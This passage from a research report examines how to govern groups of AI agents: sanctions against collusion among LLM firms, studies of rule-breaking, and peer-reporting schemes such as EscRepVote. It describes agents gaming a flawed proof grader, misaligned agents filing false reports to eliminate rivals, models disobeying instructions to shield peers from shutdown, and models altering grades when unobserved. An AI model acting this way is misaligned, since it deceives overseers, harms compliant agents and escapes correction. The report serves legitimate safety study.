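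Suppose both firms have specialised for several rounds. Enforcement then goes through five steps.

1. A detection program called the Oracle reads the public market data. It uses fixed thresholds and no language model. It looks for firms changing their output in the same direction at once, for outputs that stay unusually similar over several rounds, for high concentration and for high specialisation.
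2. When the data cross a threshold, the Oracle opens a case that names the rule and records the evidence.
3. The published policy matches the case to the firm's current standing and requests a move, such as active to warning. A second program, the Controller, checks that the manifest permits this move and that any waiting period has passed.
4. The Controller applies the sanction attached to the move.
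5. It records the case, the evidence and the move in a log that nobody can edit afterwards. Each entry carries a digital fingerprint of the manifest, which shows what version of the rules applied.

In every round, each agent also reads a notice giving its own firm's standing, the penalties so far, how to recover and the rival's standing. The software changes the quantities an agent chooses only during a suspension, so the fines are a soft limit.

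### Warnings, fines and ways back

Sanctions become heavier if the evidence of collusion continues.

| Standing | Cost to the firm | Way back to active |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | None, but both firms see it | Wait for it to expire, or compete for several rounds |
| Fined | 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and at least 200 dollars | Restore a clean record, or use credits |
| Suspended | No production for a set time, such as five rounds | Wait for it to expire |

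A firm earns a credit after two clean rounds in a row and can hold up to three. Spending a credit lowers the firm's fine by one level. The software grants no relief while concentration is above 0.65.

A firm that loses 100% of its profit earns nothing in that round however much it makes, so the fine alone gives it no reason to start competing again. The ways back to good standing give it a reason, because it may then keep its later profits.

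Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) compare ladders of sanctions of different lengths in a companion paper on the theory, *Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety*. With only two standings, active and suspended, a designer has about three settings to choose, and even a simple agent can predict the consequences. But a small pricing oddity then brings the same penalty as a long-running cartel. Adding a warning stage takes about nine settings, and adding fines and several ways to regain standing takes at least eighteen. Longer ladders allow a more proportionate response, but they are harder to calibrate, and agents and auditors may struggle to follow them.

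They also create loopholes. The companion paper's list of faults to test for includes cycles that let a firm break the rules repeatedly without being fined. For example, a firm can collude for five rounds, receive a warning, compete for two rounds, return to active status, and repeat the pattern forever without paying a fine. A designer can close this loophole by counting warnings over a longer period.

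Firms can also stay just under a threshold. If each firm kept 76% of sales in its cheaper product, concentration would be 0.635, low enough to pass the 0.65 test for relief. Yet the tier scale classes the same outcome as strong collusion. The Oracle's separate check on specialisation might still flag the firms.

### What changed in 90 runs

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used three small, fast models from 2025 and paired them in all six possible ways. They ran each pairing 15 times under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime. The table gives the mean collusion tier.

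| Pairing | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Two GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| All runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules (45 runs), 44.4% with the written ban, and 5.6% with enforcement (5 runs). The ban seems to have reduced collusion in the Grok pair, but the GPT-5 Mini pair colluded more with the ban than without it, so a designer could not have relied on it.

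Enforcement lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. If enforcement had no effect, all six would move in the same direction only about 3% of the time, the lowest probability this kind of test can give with six pairings. Mixed pairs colluded about as much as matching ones, so admitting agents from different vendors is no substitute for enforcement.

Enforcement did not make the market competitive. Collusion was strong or severe in 22 of the 90 runs with enforcement, and no run under any regime reached tier 0. The firms' average combined profit per run fell 16%, from 79,829 to 66,815. That drop doesn't measure the benefit to buyers, because lower profits can reflect fines as well as lower prices.

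Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that a market with two firms leaves out contracts, private information and firms that enter or leave. They add that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds, and they want tests with three or more firms and with agents that can talk to one another.

The researchers tried several sets of fines and credits in pilot runs, then picked one and fixed it before collecting the 90 runs, so they could not choose whichever settings happened to look best in the final data. But the sanctions were still tuned to this market, while the ban had a single fixed wording. A better-worded ban might have narrowed the gap between the two.

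### How large a sanction has to be

Suppose an agent gains *G* by colluding and has a probability *p* of receiving a sanction that costs it *S*. On average, colluding earns it *G* − *pS* more than competing. An agent that calculates therefore has no reason to collude if

*pS* ≥ *G*

In the earlier example, two firms agreed to restrict output and each gained 100 a round. If the chance of a sanction is 25%, the sanction must cost each firm at least 400 to offset one round's gain. If the detector needs five rounds of data before it can act, each firm will have gained 500, and at the same 25% the sanction must cost at least 2,000.

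A sanction that large may be hard to collect. Each colluding firm in that example earns 900 a round, so a fine of one round's profit is less than half of what is needed. A five-round suspension would be enough, because it would cost the firm about 4,000 in lost profit. But its rival would then have the market to itself and could make 60 units and charge 70, the same output and price as the cartel, so buyers would temporarily get the outcome the rule is meant to prevent. Suspension is therefore a poor routine penalty in a market with few sellers.

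The published fines in the experiment look large enough to deter collusion, provided that detection is good. A firm that fully divides the market gains 356 a round, and the lowest fine is 35% of 1,800, or 630. This fine deters a calculating firm if the firm pays it in more than 56% of the rounds in which it colludes. The highest fine, 1,800, deters the firm if it pays in about one such round in five.

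False positives raise the sanction needed to deter collusion. If the detector also sanctions 5% of firms that are competing honestly, colluding adds only 20 percentage points to a firm's risk of being sanctioned. With a gain of 100, the sanction must then rise from 400 to 500, and each honest firm loses an average of 25 a round.

The deterrence condition suggests that someone has to recheck the sanction amounts in a governance graph when the market changes, even if the graph keeps its shape. In the companion paper, Pierucci and colleagues argue that designers need to verify a graph only once, however many agents join, because its properties don't depend on the agents. But if a third identical firm joins the earlier example, each firm earns 450 under competition and 600 in a cartel, so the gain from colluding rises from 100 to 150. If the chance of being sanctioned is 25%, the sanction must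 then cost 600 instead of 400.

The chance of detection can also vary from agent to agent. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a simulated marketplace where sellers' agents invent product features to win sales. The platform can't check the claims and sees only buyers' complaints. In their model, buyers trust highly rated sellers and complain less about their lies, so a lie from a bottom-rated seller is 4.6 times as likely to draw a complaint as one from a top-rated seller. They therefore make the penalty for the same level of complaints 4.6 times as heavy for top-rated sellers as for bottom-rated ones. This figure is an assumption of the model, and a real platform would have to estimate its own, perhaps from audits.

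### Agents that do not calculate

The condition assumes that an agent can estimate the chance and size of a sanction, connects a later fine with its earlier action, and acts only to maximize its net gain. Language-model agents often behave differently, sometimes obeying a rule even when they would gain by breaking it.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked twelve models to buy printer toner for a company. The prompt included a legal requirement to use a certified supplier. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800. When the prompt mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time, although breaking the rule would have saved $2,400.

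Okamoto and colleagues then told the models that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was 2,400 dollars. Compliance fell from 100% with no fine to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and 48% for Gemma 4 31B. Breaking the rule made financial sense in this condition, because it saved 2,400 dollars and an unlikely fine of the same amount would cost less on average. When the fine was large and an audit was likely, Gemini again complied in every trial. Five models complied in every trial with or without the small fine.

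Okamoto and colleagues compare the drop to a study of daycare centres, in which a fine for collecting children late led more parents to be late, apparently because they treated the fine as a price. Announcing a fine that is too small may therefore be worse than announcing none. Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the amounts out of prompts for models that react this way. That is hard to reconcile with a public rule graph, since anyone checking the enforcer needs to know the amounts. Owners and auditors could still read the manifest while the agents receive a shorter notice without the amounts.

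News about other companies had a large effect on some models. In a version that stated the regulation as a neutral fact and described weak enforcement, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time. When told that a similar company had paid a fine, it complied 92% of the time. This supports showing each firm its rival's standing, as the market experiment did. But Okamoto and colleagues ran only 25 trials in each condition, so small differences mean little. No agent lost any money either, and paying a fine might affect agents differently from reading about one.

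Agents may also not respond to punishment as people do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares people and simulated agents in a game where players decide how many tokens to contribute. Letting people punish one another raised contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens. With agents, contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on the size of the model. Designers therefore can't assume that a sanction that has worked on people will work on agents.

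### Fines or notices?

The market experiment can't separate the effects of the fines and the notices, because the enforced regime had both. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute the result to incentives, and they may be right, but some of their data suggest otherwise. The software acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Firms that had worked out from the start that collusion would be unprofitable would have avoided most of these sanctions.

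One notice shows how little a fine could deter a firm. By round 25, a firm run by GPT-5 Mini had paid $3,028 in penalties, most recently in round 11. It faced a penalty rate of 100% but still had no clean rounds to its credit. Had it gained the full $356 from market division every round, it would have made about $8,900, nearly three times what it had paid.

Besides announcing fines, the notices told the agents to "diversify across commodities" and reported how many clean rounds they still needed. An agent could follow this advice without thinking about money, and its collusion tier would fall because the tier measures specialisation. The written ban also told agents not to specialise, but the same text told them to maximise their firm's profit, and it never changed in response to what they did.

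The marketplace experiment by Yang and colleagues comes closer to separating the two. When a seller's agent lied, complaints lowered its rating and it lost sales. This penalty barely changed how much the agents lied, even when they also received a neutral note. Lying fell sharply when a drop in rating triggered a short note telling the agent to watch its reputation and sales and reconsider what might have hurt them. A version that kept the lesson in memory reduced the share of invented claims by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two.

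Yang and colleagues conclude that the agents became honest out of self-interest, because they lied freely when there was no penalty. But no group in that comparison received the pointed note without the penalty. They also report that agents became honest even without a penalty when the note appeared in every round. The market notices appeared in every round too, so they could have worked the same way. The wording matters, though, since a standing explanation of how lying hurts ratings and sales left about half of the added claims false.

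The distinction matters even to a designer who only wants less collusion. If the notices caused most of the reduction, a simpler system without fines might achieve nearly as much, but it might also fail as soon as an owner told its agent to ignore the notices. A run with notices but no fines, and another with fines but no advice, would show how much each contributes.

### Specialisation without collusion

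Firms can specialise just because they are good at different things. The tier scale partly allows for this by counting only specialisation beyond the competitive level, but it doesn't include prices. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, agents in the original game often settled on making about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. The table compares this outcome with competition and with a profitable division of the market, using the costs and prices given earlier.

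| Each firm's output | Price | Profit per firm | Buyers' surplus per product | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition: 47 and 27 | 63.3 | 1,444 | 1,344 | 0 |
| Specialised: 80 and 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 | 1,806 | 4 |
| Divided: 60 and 0 | 70 | 1,800 | 900 | 4 |

Firms that make 80 and 5 units score as severe colluders, yet they charge less than competing firms would and earn slightly less too. The tiers alone therefore don't show how many of the 45 severe runs without rules harmed buyers. Two of the Oracle's four signals also measure concentration and specialisation, so the software may fine firms for an outcome that benefits buyers and then count it as a success when they abandon it.

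Lin and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring market division and harm to buyers separately. They divide buyers' surplus by what it would be under competition, so a value below 1 means buyers lose. In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm took over one product completely and the ratio fell to about 0.73. Across six models, many could divide a market but only a few restricted output at buyers' expense. A detector could use the same ratio and open a case only when firms both specialise and leave buyers worse off. Like the no-loser test, it would need data on the firms' costs.

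Another protection is a tolerance band, which ignores complaints below a set threshold. In Yang and colleagues' marketplace, even honest sellers receive some complaints by mistake. A flat penalty with no tolerance cut their sales to 91% of normal, and a threshold slightly above the usual error rate restored them to 100%. The platform could estimate that rate without knowing who was lying, as long as nearly honest sellers were the largest group.

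An agent can exploit the band by lying just rarely enough to stay under the threshold. Yang and colleagues calculate that this does little harm when complaints are reliable but more when they are noisy. The agents they told to exploit the band lied too often and lost their ratings, though agents that are better at calculating might stay within it.

### Who checks the enforcer

Enforcement software decides what counts as evidence and whom to penalize, so its errors can do harm. The market experiment has some protection against abuse. The Controller can't invent a penalty, because it can only take actions listed in the published manifest, and anyone with the manifest and the market data can reproduce its decisions. This is easier because the detector is a fixed program that doesn't use a language model, so it gives the same answer each time.

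A language model in that role would be harder to predict. In *Outraged AI* (2025), models could pay to punish unfair divisions of 30 points. They punished more often than people did and were less sensitive to the cost. People punished more as the split became more unequal, while the models' response jumped when the split moved from 15 each to 16 and 14, then stayed about the same for larger gaps. The models tested are now old, but an enforcer with this habit would defeat the purpose of graduated sanctions by treating a trivial breach much like a serious one.

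The graph can include limits on the enforcer's power. In the market experiment, the software rejected 244 requests to suspend a firm because the evidence of coordination had not lasted long enough. However, the same team wrote the rules, set the thresholds and chose how to measure success. On a real platform, different parties should do these jobs, and the party that runs the enforcer should not keep the fines, since it would profit from finding violations.

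Checking that the enforcer followed its rules also doesn't show whether the rules were good. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set the thresholds to avoid false accusations, accepting that the software would miss some collusion in the early rounds. The log contains no case for a missed violation, so an auditor has to rerun the detector on the market data with other thresholds to find the firms that the official settings missed.

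## Having agents report one another

Detection was easy in the market experiment because there were only two firms and all their quantities and prices were public. On a large platform, a violation may be in a private message, or in one of thousands of posts that only a few other agents will read. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) note in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* that enforcement by a single authority becomes impractical in large, distributed systems, and they favour having agents supervise one another. A simple way to do this is peer reporting, where an agent that notices a violation tells the platform, and the platform decides what to do.

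Agents already read each other's posts and messages, so having them report one another saves the platform much of the work of monitoring. Economists studied the idea long before AI agents existed. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes an article by the economist Hal Varian, who gives the example of rewarding citizens who turn in criminals. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) notes a practical drawback, that the agents' programmers have to build the monitoring in. This matters less now, because a platform can give a language-model agent a reporting tool and explain it in the prompt.

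### Paying agents to check each other's posts

Watching still takes some effort, and an agent gains little by doing it. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) proposes a token system that rewards it. An agent pays one token to post. Before the post appears, an agent that is short of tokens can volunteer to check it, and earns tokens only if it finds a violation. If a share *b* of posts break the rules, the reward is 1/*b* tokens. For example, if one post in 20 is bad, each discovery earns 20 tokens, so a check earns one token on average, enough for one post. The agents pay one another, so the number of tokens stays constant. Nobody would volunteer if there were too many tokens, and many agents couldn't afford to post if there were too few.

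This system can catch every bad post if agents break the rules only by accident, but Alechina and colleagues prove that it can't keep doing so if they break them deliberately. If checkers caught every violation, agents would stop attempting them. Checkers would then find nothing and stop looking, and agents would again benefit from breaking the rules.

The platform can still make violations as rare as it likes. Suppose a good post is worth 1 to its author and a bad one is worth κ. If the platform sends a random share 1 − 1/κ of posts for checking, a bad post gets through with probability 1/κ and is worth 1 on average, the same as a good one. When κ is 5, the platform has to send 80% of posts for checking. The reward for finding a violation then determines how common violations are, because a higher reward makes checking worthwhile even when violations are rarer.

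These results assume that a checker can prove a violation with almost no effort, so false reports fail. But whether an advertisement is misleading is often a matter of judgment, and an agent may gain by accusing a rival that has done nothing wrong.

### A test with advertisers, chatbots and fishers

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested what language-model agents do with a reporting tool in three simulated environments:

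- In the social media environment, 16 to 64 agents each advertise a product. In every round, 64 simulated users vote for the posts they like best.
- In the chatbot environment, agents compete in pairs to answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer.
- In the fishery, 4 to 20 agents catch fish from one lake. If they take too many, the stock collapses and nobody earns anything more.

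The agents' prompts contained rules adapted from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for fisheries. Half the agents in each group were meant to comply and the other half were misaligned, meaning they tended to put their goals ahead of the rules. Each run lasted up to 15 rounds, and the researchers ran each setting with eight random seeds.

They produced misaligned agents in two ways. They fine-tuned some copies of Qwen3-Next-80B on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments, and the compliant copies on good advice and secure code. They gave other agents one of three aggressive prompts to make them misaligned. The mildest told the agents to win at all costs, the second also hinted that they could use the enforcement system to remove competitors, and the third explicitly told them to file reports to do so.

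In the first tests, the platform immediately removed any agent that another agent reported, and a removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the run.

### Why the fishery was different

In the social media and chatbot environments, the fine-tuned misaligned agents filed a far larger share of their reports against innocent agents than the compliant agents did. The platform removed compliant agents almost as fast as violators. Some misaligned agents explained their reports in their written reasoning, including one that reported a competitor with a similar product because "it's always good to eliminate competition".

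In the fishery, agents with the same fine-tuning filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt argue that the difference comes from what the agents stood to gain. An advertiser benefits when any competitor is removed, honest or not, while a fisher benefits most from the removal of agents that overfish. The lake starts with 3,000 fish and can replace at most 225 a round, but each agent can catch up to 100. If 20 agents all took the maximum, they would empty the lake in the second round of fishing.

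The share of violators doesn't seem to explain why accusations were more accurate in the fishery than in the chatbot environment. In the researchers' samples, their automated judge flagged 55% of agents in the fishery and 56% in the chatbot environment, so random accusations would have been about as accurate in both. The judge flagged 31% of agents on social media, and this lower rate could explain part of the difference there.

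The chatbot result has another weakness. Agents rarely reported anyone in early trials, so the researchers reminded them to think about improving their leaderboard position and about whether to report their last opponent. Mentioning the two together may have suggested filing false reports to move up the leaderboard. However, the compliant agents received the same reminder and still filed few false reports.

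The agents with aggressive prompts behaved almost the opposite way. On social media and in the chatbot environment, those told only to win at all costs filed modestly more false reports than compliant agents, and matched the fine-tuned agents only after being given a hint. In the fishery, even the mildest aggressive prompt led to so many false reports that the platform removed most of the group within three rounds. A platform therefore can't tell from its agents' incentives alone whether they will report honestly.

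The number of competitors made no clear difference to how often agents lied, even though removing one competitor helps less when there are more of them. If 64 votes are spread evenly, removing one of 16 advertisers raises each remaining advertiser's share from 4 votes to about 4.3, while removing one of 64 raises it from 1 to about 1.02. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that even the smaller gain could be worth having because agents lost nothing by making a false report. They add that current models may not be sophisticated enough to adapt to the level of competition.

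### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms. The original rule, which they call Naive, removes every reported agent without requiring evidence, so a false report has as much power as a true one.

Under Checked, a small language model reads the rules, the accused agent's recent actions and the reason for the report. The platform removes the agent only if the model finds a clear violation. This stops many false reports, but the platform must pay for each check, and an agent whose report fails can try again in the next round.

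Backfire adds a penalty by removing the reporter if the check fails. This stops an agent from flooding the system with accusations, but an honest agent can be removed because of its own mistake or the checker's. If an honest agent files one valid report in each of 15 rounds and the checker wrongly rejects 10% of valid reports, the agent has only a 21% chance of remaining after all 15.

RepVote gives each agent a reputation based on its past reports:

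ρ = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

Here *v* is the number of its reports that the checker has confirmed and *f* is the number that it has rejected. A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. When one agent reports another, the platform adds the reporter's reputation to the reported agent's suspicion score and runs a check once the score reaches 2/3. A new agent's report is therefore enough to trigger a check on its own. If that report is false, the reporter's reputation falls to 1/2, so its next report needs support from another agent. After the check, the platform resets the suspicion score to zero and updates the reputation of every agent that contributed to it.

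RepVote gives persistent liars less influence and removes the need to check many of their reports. But an agent can restore its reputation with accurate reports and then lie again. As long as fewer than a third of its reports are false, its reputation can stay above 2/3 indefinitely.

EscRepVote makes each false report more damaging than the last:

ρ = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*))

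With *k* = 3, the setting used in the main tests, the first false report adds 3 to the denominator, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. If *c* is the total added, an agent needs 2*c* confirmed reports to return to a reputation of 2/3. The table shows a new agent's reputation after each of its first false reports and how many confirmed reports it would then need to return to 2/3.

| False reports | RepVote: reputation | RepVote: valid reports needed | EscRepVote: reputation | EscRepVote: valid reports needed |
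|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.10 | 36 |

An agent that files 300 reports and keeps its reputation at 2/3 or higher throughout can make 100 of them false under RepVote, but only 9 under EscRepVote.

The same formula penalizes honest agents that report often. If the checker wrongly rejects 10% of an agent's valid reports, the agent's reputation under EscRepVote returns to 2/3 after 20 reports and falls to 0.36 after 100, compared with 0.89 under RepVote. Ye and Steinhardt's runs were probably too short for this to matter much, but a permanent platform would lose its most diligent reporters. One solution would be to let old rejections expire.

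EscRepVote also never removes an agent just for lying, so a discredited agent stays until someone else reports it for a violation. Several discredited agents can still trigger a check by accusing the same target, since two reputations of 1/3 add up to 2/3. But they can't get the target removed unless the checker also makes a mistake.

### No mechanism won everywhere

Ye and Steinhardt compared the mechanisms by tracking the share of violators and the share of compliant agents that each mechanism removed over a run. They plotted one share against the other and divided the area under the curve by the area that random removals would give. A score of 1 is no better than chance, and higher scores are better.

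| Environment and misaligned agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Social, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Social, hint to abuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Social, told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
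| Chatbot, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbot, hint to abuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot, told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery, hint to abuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

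EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and third by a small margin in the other. Its lowest score was 1.77, while every other mechanism scored 1.25 or less in at least one setting.

Backfire came first in five of the six settings where the prompts encouraged agents to abuse reports, because those agents lied so often that they got themselves removed. But it scored 0.72 with the fine-tuned agents in the chatbot environment, worse than removing agents at random. Ye and Steinhardt attribute its weakness to honest mistakes and errors by the checker. They recommend EscRepVote for designers who don't know what kind of misaligned agents to expect.

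Small differences in the table may be due to chance. To test different values of *k*, the researchers ran EscRepVote with four seeds instead of eight. With *k* at 3, fine-tuned agents on social media scored 3.40, compared with the table's 2.76, and chatbots told to win scored 3.13, compared with 3.93. The best value of *k* is also uncertain. Of the four values tested, 3 scored best in six of nine settings, but in the fishery with fine-tuned agents, 5 scored twice as high as 3.

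EscRepVote used less of the checker's time than Checked in eight settings, but in the worst case it used 71% more. The checker was a very small model, and none of the misaligned agents tried to deceive it directly, though Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker might.

A real platform would probably also have fewer violators than these groups, where half the agents were misaligned. Honest mistakes could then make up a larger share of reports, which would probably hurt Backfire most.

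### Making a false report cost something

A milder alternative to removal is to make reporters pay a deposit, which *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes for collusion among robots and other agents with physical bodies. Every agent pays an honesty deposit when it joins. A member of a colluding group can then report the others anonymously by submitting evidence and a second deposit. If the report is valid, the accused agents lose their honesty deposits, and the reporter gets its second deposit back with a reward. If the report is invalid, the reporter loses the second deposit.

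The right size for the deposit depends on how good the checker is. Suppose a false report that succeeds earns a liar *G* from the loss of a competitor and a reward *R*. If the checker accepts false reports with probability *q*, a deposit *D* makes lying unprofitable on average when

*q*(*G* + *R*) ≤ (1 − *q*)*D*

Let *G* be 400 and *R* be 100. If the checker accepts 10% of false reports, a deposit of 56 is enough. An honest reporter whose valid reports succeed 80% of the time gains about 69 per report on average. But if the checker accepts half of all false reports, the deposit has to be 500, and the same reporter loses an average of 20 per report. The platform could raise the reward, but this would also make lying more attractive. A deposit therefore works only if the checker can tell true reports from false ones fairly reliably.

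The best evidence of secret collusion often comes from the colluding agents themselves. Idowu and colleagues suggest copying the leniency programmes that competition authorities use against cartels. The first agent to report an arrangement and hand over its logs would escape punishment, and later ones would get less relief. The manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing the European trucks cartel.

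However, agents that expect never to get caught have no reason to want immunity, so leniency works best alongside a detector that has a realistic chance of catching them. A cash reward could persuade agents to report even without such a detector, but it could also tempt an agent to organise a cartel just to report it.

### Objectors with nowhere to turn

In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, the platform asked agents to report violations and always acted on Naive reports. Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Paglieri and colleagues, September 2026) describes a group in which agents objected without being asked, but nobody received their complaints in time.

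According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, researchers gave 100 agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 mathematical conjectures to prove. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library. A program graded each proof and added accepted ones to the library. The prompt forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect and reject any attempt.

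The agents solved 37 problems with valid proofs in the first 57 minutes. One agent then found a flaw in the grading program that let it pass off worthless proofs as valid. Its accepted proofs went into the library, where other agents found them and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the group had worthless proofs accepted for all 34 remaining problems.

Of the 100 agents, 62 never noticed the flaw. Among the 38 that knew about it, objectors outnumbered cheaters by 24 to 14. Nine of the cheaters cheated readily, and the other five refused at first. But cheating was much faster than honest work, and once an agent had submitted an accepted proof, that problem was closed to everyone else. Even a few cheaters could use up the problems while most of the group was still working on them.

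This also helps explain why some agents started cheating. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that some of them saw false proofs go unpunished and concluded that the warning in the prompt was a bluff. Others gave up on honest work after repeatedly losing problems to cheaters.

The objectors audited proofs, warned other agents, proposed fixes to the grader and demanded that the organisers take away the cheaters' credit, and one stopped working in protest. They also filed complaints through a feedback tool, but nobody read these until after the run. Clark notes that the agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that submitted it.

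Someone reading the complaints might have stopped the cheating, but only by acting within minutes. An automatic response would have been safer, such as keeping a disputed proof out of the library and its problem open until a second program had checked the proof. That program would need to be independent of the grader. If the platform had used the same flawed grader to check complaints, it would have rejected them and, under Backfire, removed the objectors. Agents could also abuse a temporary hold to delay a competitor, so the platform would still need to track each reporter's record.

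Restricting communication might have slowed the cheating, but objectors would also have had more trouble finding and exposing it. The Indian Express reports that the researchers instead recommend open channels that people can monitor, graduated sanctions, and rules the agents help make.

### What one case study can show

The DeepMind study shows that cheating can spread through a group despite a written ban, and that some agents may object without being told to. It can't show how often either would happen elsewhere, because the figures of 14% and 24% come from one model, one kind of task and one scoring rule that put honest agents at a disadvantage. The Next Web reports that the behaviour appeared again in independent runs, so it was probably not a fluke, but repeating the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a different model or without the race for problems.

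In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) got quite different results with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agents had to repair software, but a test they were not allowed to change made success impossible. In 53 runs, Zhang told them that another agent had changed the test without being punished, and none of them followed its example. When a forged message claimed that someone had authorised the change, agents edited the test in 3 of 52 runs.

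Zhang's agents lost nothing when another agent cheated, while DeepMind's lost problems they might have solved. This suggests that seeing another agent cheat may not be enough to make agents cheat too. But the experiments also used different models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of competition. Each model also had only three to seven runs in each version of the test with the unpunished agent.

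In the same experiment, Claude Fable 5.1 referred the problem to a person in all 53 of its runs under Zhang's own instructions. When Zhang instead used wording from an existing benchmark, which told agents to stop if they found a faulty test, the model referred the problem to a person in only 6 of 28 runs, although it still had the option. A platform that wants reports should probably tell agents whom to inform, as well as when to stop.

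### Choosing the reporters

Although competing agents may report one another too much, agents that work well together may report too little. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study led by Dawn Song at Berkeley, found that all eight models tested would disobey instructions in order to protect another model from shutdown, especially if that model had been cooperative.

The agents best placed to notice a violation may therefore be poor choices to report it. Ideally, a reporter should have no history with the agent it watches and nothing to gain from that agent's removal. A marketplace platform could assign an agent that sells nothing and has never dealt with a particular seller to review that seller's messages. The platform should also keep any description of past dealings with the seller out of the reviewer's instructions, since the models in the Berkeley study became protective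 after only reading about earlier interactions.

When all the agents compete with one another, the platform can choose reporters at random. Ye and Steinhardt suggest requiring each agent to review another randomly chosen agent every few rounds. In a group of 64, an agent that wanted to remove a particular competitor would have a 1 in 63 chance of being assigned it in any review. Compulsory reviews would also cover agents that nobody would otherwise report, although some reviewers might approve everything to save effort.

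Idowu and colleagues propose dedicated whistleblower agents, which the platform would reward for reporting. It should reward them only for reports that pass an independent check, because otherwise they would gain more by accusing everyone. The platform would also need to check the whistleblowers. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that some models in the Berkeley study graded their peers accurately when they thought people were watching but altered the scores when they thought nobody was. The platform could occasionally plant a known violation among a whistleblower's ordinary cases, without any sign that it was a test, and see whether the whistleblower reports it.

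## Testing the rules on the whole group

Before launch, a designer can test how the limits, the constitution and the enforcement work together by running the whole group in a simulation close to the real work and comparing its behaviour under different rules.

### Three arms and four measures

The comparison needs at least three arms. In the first, the agents have tasks but no rules. In the second, they read the rules but nothing enforces them. In the third, software or other agents enforce the same rules. Everything else should stay the same, including the tasks, models and tools. The second arm is needed to show whether the wording alone is enough, which it was not in the market experiment.

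In each arm, the designer should measure violations caught, compliant agents wrongly punished, work completed and harm to outsiders.

The share of violations caught means little unless the tester knows how many there were, so the tester has to plant some or have people read a random sample of the records. It also helps to compare the number of violations with and without the rules. Suppose a group commits 100 violations without rules and 10 with enforcement, which catches 5 of them. The catch rate is only 50%, but the rules prevented 90 violations.

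The list of measures has to include completed work, because a group that does nothing breaks no rules. To measure harm to outsiders, the tester needs data that the detector doesn't use, such as what buyers paid. If both rely on the same signals, any harm the detector misses will also be missing from the results.

### Changing who is in the group

The fairness of a punishment system depends heavily on the share of violators, which was half in Ye and Steinhardt's groups. Suppose a system punishes 90% of violators and 5% of compliant agents. In a group of 100 with 50 violators, it punishes 45 violators and two or three compliant agents. With only 5 violators, it punishes four or five violators and about five compliant agents, so roughly half the agents it punishes have done nothing wrong. A designer could test shares of zero, 5%, 20% and 50%. Wrongful punishments are easiest to count at zero,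 because every punishment is then a mistake.

The results also depend on which models are in the group. In the experiment where three Claude agents had to convert one codebase to different languages, Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. The designer should therefore repeat the test whenever an owner changes models, and test mixed groups if the platform will admit them.

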